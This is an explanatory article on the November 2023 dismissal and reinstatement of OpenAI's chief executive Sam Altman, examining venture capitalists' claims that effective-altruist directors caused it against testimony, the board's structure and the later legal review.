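# Venture Capitalists' Attacks on Effective-Altruist Directors at OpenAI

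## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Several well-known venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies) blamed the affair on effective altruism, a movement to which at least two of the directors had close ties. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, was the most direct. Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and others attacked on other grounds, and the quarrel grew into a longer dispute about what kind of person should sit on an AI company's board. How far the charge holds depends on the nature of the movement, the board's powers, the people who held them and the pressure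 that brought Altman back.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history, dates the movement's formal start to February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. At the time, the movement was publicly associated with carefully choosing charities for the world's poor. Part of it later prioritized risks from advanced AI, including existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. One reason was that these risks were neglected. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explains that EA groups look for causes other funders overlook, and that they were funding research on AI's long-term consequences well before most people had used a language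 model. Critics had long objected that the movement preferred abstract mathematics to the structural causes of poverty, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) found that those objections were growing louder as millions of dollars went to more remote dangers.

One of the funds in that 2022 article was the FTX Future Fund, which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the best-known effective altruists. He had set out to get rich as fast as possible so that he could give the money away. FTX collapsed a month after the article appeared. Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him in early November 2023, about two weeks before Altman's dismissal. The scandal damaged the movement's reputation, and not only because he belonged to it. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for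 the OpenAI Debacle?*, an issue of the AI newsletter Obsolete, reports that EA-aligned employees at Bankman-Fried's trading firm had tried to force him out in April 2018 over his dishonesty and appetite for risk. They failed, resigned together and warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he remained a trustee of the American branch until 2019.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders expected someone to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they did not want a profit-seeking company to own it. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave about $130 million, far too little for the computing power the research turned out to need. So in March 2019 the nonprofit created a business, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money.

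OpenAI (2019) announced unusual terms for its investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter, a statement of its mission and principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork began with this warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The same announcement lists Khosla Ventures as an investor.

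OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business through a limited partnership, in which the general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money and share the profits. According to Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit owned and controlled the company that served as general partner, and that company also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. That subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors in OpenAI therefore had a claim on profits but no say over who sat on the nonprofit's board.

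Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary corporation, but a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. The directors owed their duties to the charity's purposes. If they neglected those duties, typically only a fellow director or a state attorney general could sue, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. OpenAI's Charter describes the same duty as one owed to humanity. Altman presented this structure as a safeguard. In testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), he said, "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

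A serious objection to such an arrangement has little to do with the directors' philosophy. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call directors of this kind "agents without principals", since nobody can replace them and no incentive ties them to their task. They know of only two other companies that have let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors despite a sharp conflict of interest between them: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI's rival Anthropic. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. OpenAI's investors had no such power.

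### The six directors

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. Adam D'Angelo had worked at Facebook before co-founding Quora, a question-and-answer site that he still ran. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics. Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

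Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who left in March; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. According to The Wall Street Journal, their departures tipped the board towards academics and outsiders who were less loyal to Altman.

At least two of the six directors had ties to effective altruism, although OpenAI told the news site VentureBeat shortly before the dismissal that "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo's *Magic Intelligence in the Sky* expressed open disbelief, pointing out that Toner had written for an effective-altruism website in 2020 about staying motivated, and that McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the body that funds the Centre for Effective Altruism. Toner had also encountered the movement as a student in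 Melbourne and later worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to EA. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of both, had held a seat on OpenAI's board and in 2021 invited her to take his place. Her think tank started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's denial may have been accurate if it meant only that no director accepted the label, but it was wrong if it meant that none had ties to the movement.

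Platformer counted two effective-altruist directors, Toner and McCauley, because both had worked in the movement. The news site Semafor added D'Angelo and wrote that all three had "deep ties" to it. The newsletter Obsolete disputed D'Angelo's inclusion. Semafor's evidence was that he had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and voiced worries about AI like those common in EA. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, but a shared employer and a seat on a software company's board are business connections. None of the long-standing effective altruists Obsolete's writer asked considered D'Angelo one of them, and his name had never come up on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24.

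Worry about AI does not distinguish the directors from one another either. In 2023, D'Angelo, Sutskever and Altman all signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If signing it is a mark of effective altruism, then Altman, whom the board dismissed, was also an effective altruist.

The better count of directors with EA ties is two, Toner and McCauley. Removing Altman required a majority of four votes on the six-member board, so they needed both D'Angelo, the chief executive of a technology company, and Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked with Altman for eight years. Even by Semafor's count, the directors with EA ties were one vote short of a majority.

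### A paper and a Slack channel

Relations between Altman and Toner had soured a few weeks earlier. In October 2023 she and two co-authors, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a think-tank report on costly signals, which are actions that show a government or company means what it says because it gives something up by taking them. They gave the example of Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a product of similar ability. They wrote that the delay showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. They also listed others' criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, labour conditions and how easily users got round its models' safety controls.

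Toner, an OpenAI director, had praised a competitor's restraint at OpenAI's expense. Altman told her that she had harmed the company, and reportedly that the paper could cause trouble while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner told the board that she had written the paper for academics and wished she had phrased parts of it better. Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. The New Yorker reported that when the directors compared notes, some concluded that he had falsely told them that others supported her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" about it but denied trying to manipulate anyone.

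Toner's ties to EA were also causing unease by then. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's leaders worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and some of those fears centred on her. Two days before the dismissal, executives took up the problem on Slack, in a channel Sutskever belonged to, and one of them called for OpenAI to "uplevel" its "independence", by which he or she meant its distance from the movement. It is unclear whether anyone in the channel proposed removing particular directors. But the discussion took place before investors began complaining about the dismissal, so the wish to be rid of the EA connection did not start with the venture capitalists.

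### Five days in November

Altman learned of the decision on a video call at about noon on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect. In a public statement that day, the directors said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no other reason and no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had committed some $10 billion to OpenAI that year, had received almost no warning.

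The explanations that followed added to the confusion. Sutskever told staff that the dismissal was necessary to ensure that OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit, which some of them took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out malfeasance and any problem with finance, safety or security, and spoke of "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* observed that Silicon Valley's investors were rallying to Altman in the absence of a clear explanation. The directors said little more for months, and most people had formed their view of the events by the time the directors gave their fullest accounts in interviews and testimony.

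Microsoft and the venture firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global also reportedly sought Altman's return in private, and investors drew up a list of possible new directors. On Saturday the board agreed in principle to resign and take him back, then let the deadline pass. Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. That night the directors instead chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. They had also approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a deal that might have merged the two companies, but he had turned them down. Shear, too, denied that the board had acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

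On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there, which their colleagues could join. Some 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. He and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists him on the board of the nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025.

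The venture investors had no vote, and their complaints had no legal force. They had helped bring the directors into negotiations by Saturday, yet on Sunday night the directors still felt able to appoint Shear. By Monday, the staff could leave for Microsoft, which could give the researchers both salaries and computers. Without them, OpenAI could neither pursue its mission nor pay its investors. Much of Microsoft's investment also took the form of computing power, which OpenAI needed every day, and Fortune (2023) described Nadella as working from the outset to use it as a bargaining chip.

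Whatever loyalty the employees felt, they also had money at stake. Many held equity, and the dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale went ahead after Altman's return. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remark that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain financially. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people who are not traditional shareholders but to whom a company has given a large interest in its future profits. OpenAI's founders had set up safeguards against investors, but then gave much the same financial incentive to the staff, without whom the board could not run the company. Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, told DailyAI that the board had held the power on paper, but that in practice much of it lay with Altman, the employees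 and Microsoft.

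## Vinod Khosla's article and the reasons for the firing

On Monday 20 November 2023, as OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Vinod Khosla published an opinion article titled *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* in The Information, a technology news site. Khosla had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and now ran Khosla Ventures. The directors had barely explained their decision, and Khosla argued that they had acted on a misguided creed.

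### Khosla's argument

Khosla made several claims in his opening paragraphs, and most of them could be true even if effective altruism had nothing to do with the dismissal. He had long held that the wrong board can damage a company, and he thought the weekend had illustrated this. He argued that impressive policy credentials can give a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate, citing Helen Toner's job title at Georgetown as an example. He wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism "and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also held that the best companies follow their founders' vision, and named Altman as one such founder.

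Khosla admitted that founders sometimes go wrong, but wrote that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones." That is a sensible rule for a venture investor with stakes in many companies, because one great success can pay for many failures. A board oversees only one company and has to judge whether that company's founder is a good one. Ilya Sutskever, whose vote the majority needed, was also a co-founder of OpenAI, so the dismissal was partly a quarrel between founders.

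The point about doctors and tutors depends on how the harm of delay compares with the risk from AI. If AI will soon bring medical care and teaching to everyone, every month of delay deprives people of both, and only a real chance of catastrophe could justify it. Khosla thought the chance negligible. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient*, reported that at a conference on 12 December 2023 he put the risk of sentient AI killing humanity at about that of an asteroid destroying everyone. He said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher, because whoever won the AI race would win the economic race. Altman had signed the public statement on extinction from AI, so Khosla disagreed on this point with the founder he was defending as well as with the directors.

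According to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, Khosla called existential risk "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do at another conference, but he accepted that biological and cyber risks were real. He also gave President Biden's executive order on AI a grudging "okay".

By December his view of the directors had hardened. In the article he had blamed the "misapplication" of effective altruism, which leaves open that it could be applied well. Now he spoke of "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He also said that OpenAI was "much better off today than it was a month ago", which is hard to reconcile with the title of his article. If the company was better off within three weeks, the board had set back very little, although Khosla could fairly reply that this was only because the directors lost.

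Days before the dismissal, Khosla said that people "get hung up on structure". His article fits that attitude, since he blamed the board members rather than the legal structure that gave them their power. Yet that structure denied OpenAI's investors any say in who the directors were.

Khosla became OpenAI's first venture capital investor in 2019, according to Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*. He invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, twice his largest initial investment in 40 years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *He wanted to be CEO*, reports that Khosla sent his fund's backers a letter of apology admitting how foolhardy the investment looked. OpenAI capped returns at 100 times the money invested, so his stake could pay out as much as $5 billion.

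The article disclosed the investment. That financial interest is a good reason to check the article's claim about the directors' motives, the only claim readers could not check for themselves in November 2023. The interest does not make the argument wrong.

### The complaints about Altman

The dismissal raises three separate questions: whether effective altruism caused it, whether it was justified, and whether the board handled it competently. Much of the evidence on all three comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, accused Altman and the company of abandoning their charitable mission. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they questioned under oath the people who had dismissed him.

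Sutskever gave the most detailed account, in a deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the partial text posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and one of them, "most likely" Adam D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman.

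Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman. *OpenAI #16*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes at length from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation. The investigation describes a dossier of about seventy pages on the two men, so the memo on Altman was probably the larger part of it.

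Most or all of the screenshots in that memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In testimony played to the jury in May 2026, she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also accused him of undermining her and of deceiving her and others at times. No one had counted Murati or Sutskever among the effective-altruist directors, and Murati had no vote.

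Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two directors with ties to the movement, gave much the same reasons. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She also cited his manipulation of board processes and complaints from two members of his inner management team, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She had learned of ChatGPT's release only when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

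Effective altruists were not the only directors irritated over ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, who left the board months before the dismissal, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the chatbot's release without any communication with the directors. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony against Altman warrants some caution.

The other witnesses had interests too. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati had founded a competing company. Sutskever's testimony carries more weight because it ran against his interests. He still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But the four accounts are not all independent, since much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati.

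There is also evidence from the weekend itself, before there was a lawsuit to prepare for. Early on Sunday 19 November, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella and other senior colleagues "our best understanding of what was going on". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email from the court record. Scott began with a growing conflict between Sutskever and Altman "over a variety of issues". Scott was not on the board, but his account supports Sutskever's on where the trouble started. The New Yorker reported that in a tense call after the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the exchange.

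Sutskever was hardly acting on Toner's behalf either. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Within weeks he voted with her for the dismissal. This counts against the claim that the dismissal was a project of the movement, because Toner was one of its two members on the board and Sutskever would have been its most important recruit.

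### Safety and the directors' ties to effective altruism

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development.

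Khosla claimed that the directors sacrificed progress to an exaggerated fear of AI. Taken at face value, the investigators' finding that neither safety nor speed was behind the vote refutes that explanation. But safety was still part of the directors' case, because some of the alleged deceptions were about it. Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026). Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, which concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had to pass an internal safety board before release. The New Yorker also reported that Microsoft had tried out an early version of ChatGPT in India without a required safety review, and that Altman had left this out of many hours of briefings to the board. McCauley heard about it from an employee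 who took her aside after a meeting.

The directors' view of AI also affected how much a lie mattered to them. A director who expected AI to be an ordinary software business might have put up with more dishonesty. Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the memos as proof that they could not trust a man whose job put humanity's future in his hands. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

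The best version of Khosla's causal claim is that worry about advanced AI may have lowered the directors' tolerance for a chief executive they thought dishonest. That is much weaker than the claim he published. But effective altruists were not alone in this worry. Sutskever shared it, and under OpenAI's own Charter, every director was supposed to put the mission first.

One of Toner's remarks seems to support Khosla more directly. After the dismissal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The press had reported the remark some time before Sutskever, who was at the meeting, confirmed it under oath and recalled that she had put it "even more directly than that".

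Executives understandably found Toner's remark alarming, but it was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, since the charity existed to make AGI benefit humanity and the company was a means to that end. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No'". Toner's remark is good evidence of how far she was prepared to go once the crisis had begun, but poor evidence of why four directors had voted as they did days earlier.

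At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about Toner's past at Open Philanthropy, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. She then asked about the talks that weekend on merging OpenAI and Anthropic. Sutskever said that he had opposed a merger, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive of all. He did not know which side had made the first approach. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed his account, writing that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. The talks came after the vote, and neither witness testified that anyone had dismissed Altman in order to merge with a competitor.

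Effective altruism did matter in a less dramatic way, since it helps to explain how Toner, one of the four, came to be on the board. She owed her seat to Karnofsky, and the majority needed her vote. If OpenAI had given that seat to a friend of Altman's, Sutskever would have kept waiting. But how she got her seat does not explain why she voted as she did.

### Whether the dismissal was justified

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The two findings are compatible, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without showing that it had no alternative. WilmerHale also found that the directors' original statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described their reasons. According to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press, Bret Taylor, the new chair,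 told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. The new board nonetheless declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

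Outsiders cannot tell how well the evidence supports WilmerHale's conclusions, because OpenAI released only a summary. Many current and former employees told the New Yorker that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman told the magazine he believed everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that continuing doubts about the review might require another investigation. thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, calls the inquiry "mostly fake" and complains that it released no report and looked for specific crimes when the charge was a pattern of dishonesty.

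That description is too strong for a review on this scale, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw it. But the missing report weakens the findings, whichever side they support. The finding most useful for refuting Khosla, that safety did not drive the decision, also rests on a few sentences that OpenAI published about itself.

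The directors' evidence was cumulative. The New Yorker found no single conclusive piece of evidence in Sutskever's memos, which described incidents that could seem minor individually, such as offering the same job to two people. Murati, who had supplied many of the complaints, still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. But David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. He was assuming that Musk's side could prove those facts. Altman, asked on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy, replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

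On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI because he had sued after the statute of limitations expired. It did not decide why the board dismissed Altman or whether it should have. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, with the dismissal considered as evidence about Altman's character.

Based on what has become public, the directors had a reasonable case for losing confidence in Altman. It is harder to say whether that justified firing him immediately, partly because they did so little to test their evidence first.

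### How the board carried it out

Khosla's criticism is justified when it comes to how the board handled the firing. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people who most needed to know, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

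Little was done to check the claims in Sutskever's memo. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who said Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told her. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. His memo named several colleagues the directors might speak to, but he recalled no discussion of doing so. When asked why he had not approached such people himself, he said it "didn't occur to me". He said the affair had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

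Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board when they were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him (Fortune, 2024). If the directors believed this, they had reason to act in secret and to fear that a slow inquiry would give him time to remove one of them. But they could have acted quickly and still prepared a fuller explanation for the staff, Microsoft and Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive. Murati pressed them for a better justification and thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He later testified that he signed their letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

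Khosla was therefore right that a board can badly damage a company, and the board was inexperienced, but it does not follow that policy credentials were to blame. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had served on OpenAI's board for five years. D'Angelo, who had probably asked for the screenshots, ran his own technology company and sat on the board of another.

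## What Andreessen, Sacks and other investors said and wanted

Most other investors wrote far less than Khosla, posting a line or two on X over the first weekend, when nobody outside the boardroom knew the directors' reasons. Marc Andreessen treated the dismissal as a fight over how fast technology should move, and David Sacks blamed OpenAI's corporate structure. Others simply thought the board had done its job badly.

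### Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted "E/acc!" on the afternoon of Saturday 18 November, according to Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. E/acc stands for effective accelerationism, a loose movement that wants people to develop technology as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which is scathing about both movements, says the core belief of effective accelerationism is that the possible benefits of technology far outweigh the risks, so pushing ahead is the only ethical choice. Its followers call those who disagree "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

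The only comment of Andreessen's own that Lichtenberg quotes from that weekend is "E/acc!", which mentions no director. Other people were harsher. Andreessen reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of the Michigan company General Fabrication. Parlmer told "Doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that polite company would now shun them for quite some time. An account called "Beff Jezos — e/acc" replied to Parlmer that infiltration had always been their plan, and advised, "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined, anons."

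That was an explicit demand to choose directors by their beliefs, and it came from a pseudonymous account. It is unclear whether the thread Andreessen reposted included it. He clearly admired the account, though, having put it at the top of a list of "patron saints" a month earlier.

The list comes at the end of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long essay of 16 October in which Andreessen (2023) set out the view behind the slogan. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, and included "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among its names. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. One of them was the outlook of credentialed experts who answer to nobody, "playing God with everyone else's lives" while bearing none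 of the consequences.

Investors soon made much the same complaint as Andreessen about OpenAI's directors, though he had not been writing about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors, was a policy researcher. Investors could not remove her, and she stood to lose no money if the company failed.

In the manifesto, Andreessen also argued for leaving technology to markets. He wrote that sellers who make mistakes must learn or go out of business, while institutions without that discipline can keep making them. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces and everyone else gets the other 98%. He concluded that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. If that is right, an ordinary company would spread most of the benefits of AI without a charity in charge.

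But the estimate concerns how innovators and the public share the gains from technology. It does not measure the chance of a disaster, and worry about disaster was the reason for giving OpenAI's nonprofit control over its investors. Andreessen hardly argues against that worry and instead attributes it to resentment in the people who hold it.

He also had money at stake. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) lists Andreessen Horowitz among OpenAI's backers, with Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global. Most of these firms had invested that April, in a $300 million share purchase that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. The employee share sale planned for the autumn valued it at nearly three times as much. The dismissal put that gain in doubt, but Andreessen had published his opinions before it happened.

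Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, criticized the board more directly, but conditionally. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quotes him as writing that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the directors had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue them. WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal, which counts against Armstrong's premise. The share sale also went ahead, so the $80 billion was not lost.

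### Sacks's programme

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and ally of Elon Musk, posted the most complete set of demands that weekend, which Lichtenberg quotes in full. Sacks summed them up as "undo all the shenanigans." He wrote that Altman should get his job back and that "founders and investors who have skin in the game," meaning a personal stake in how the board's decisions turn out, should replace the board. He also wanted the nonprofit to become a C-corp, the usual form of American business corporation, whose shareholders elect the directors, and he wanted Musk to receive shares for having put in the first $40 million or more.

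Sacks's friendship with Musk is more relevant than any financial interest. Mathews does not list Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, among the backers, so Sacks had less obvious reason than Khosla or Andreessen to protect an investment.

The demands for a new board and for a C-corp were connected, because OpenAI's limit on directors with a financial stake ruled out a board made up of investors unless the structure changed too. Sacks, unlike Khosla, recognized that he objected to the whole structure. Under the same structure, investors could have disliked the next directors just as much and had no more power over them.

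The demand for Musk's shares is harder to defend. Musk had given his money to a charity, and a donor does not ordinarily become a part-owner when the charity turns out to control something valuable. The demand also does not fit the idea of a war between accelerationists and doomers, because Lichtenberg describes Musk as the surprising leader of the doomers. Musk later made nearly the opposite complaint in court, where he sought $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for betraying the nonprofit mission that his ally had wanted to abolish, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

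Sacks discussed the crisis again on This Week in Startups on 21 November. The notes to the episode, *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), list among its topics Silicon Valley's "battle-tested standard structure" and Altman's incentives "or lack thereof". Altman held no equity in OpenAI, which is awkward for the investors who wanted him back, because by Sacks's standard he had no more of a financial stake than the directors who had dismissed him.

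### Criticism of how the board behaved

Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel, was among the first to attack the board. Late on Friday 17 November he posted that this was "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", when Apple's board pushed out Steve Jobs. He called it shocking and irresponsible, and unfair to Altman, Greg Brockman and "all the builders in OpenAI", as Axios reported. He did not mention effective altruism in the post.

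Conway clearly sided with Altman. *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Conway and Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky helped talk Altman out of starting a rival company. Altman credited them with working "around the clock for days" and thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without them. The article doesn't mention any investment by Conway in OpenAI.

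Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is one of a board's main jobs, so "coup" wrongly suggests that the directors seized a power that was not theirs. The Apple comparison supports the directors here. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, recount that after two of Apple's computers sold badly, its directors sided with the other chief, John Sculley, over Steve Jobs, and that people still disagree about whether Jobs quit or was fired. Apple's board had the authority to make that choice, even if it chose badly.

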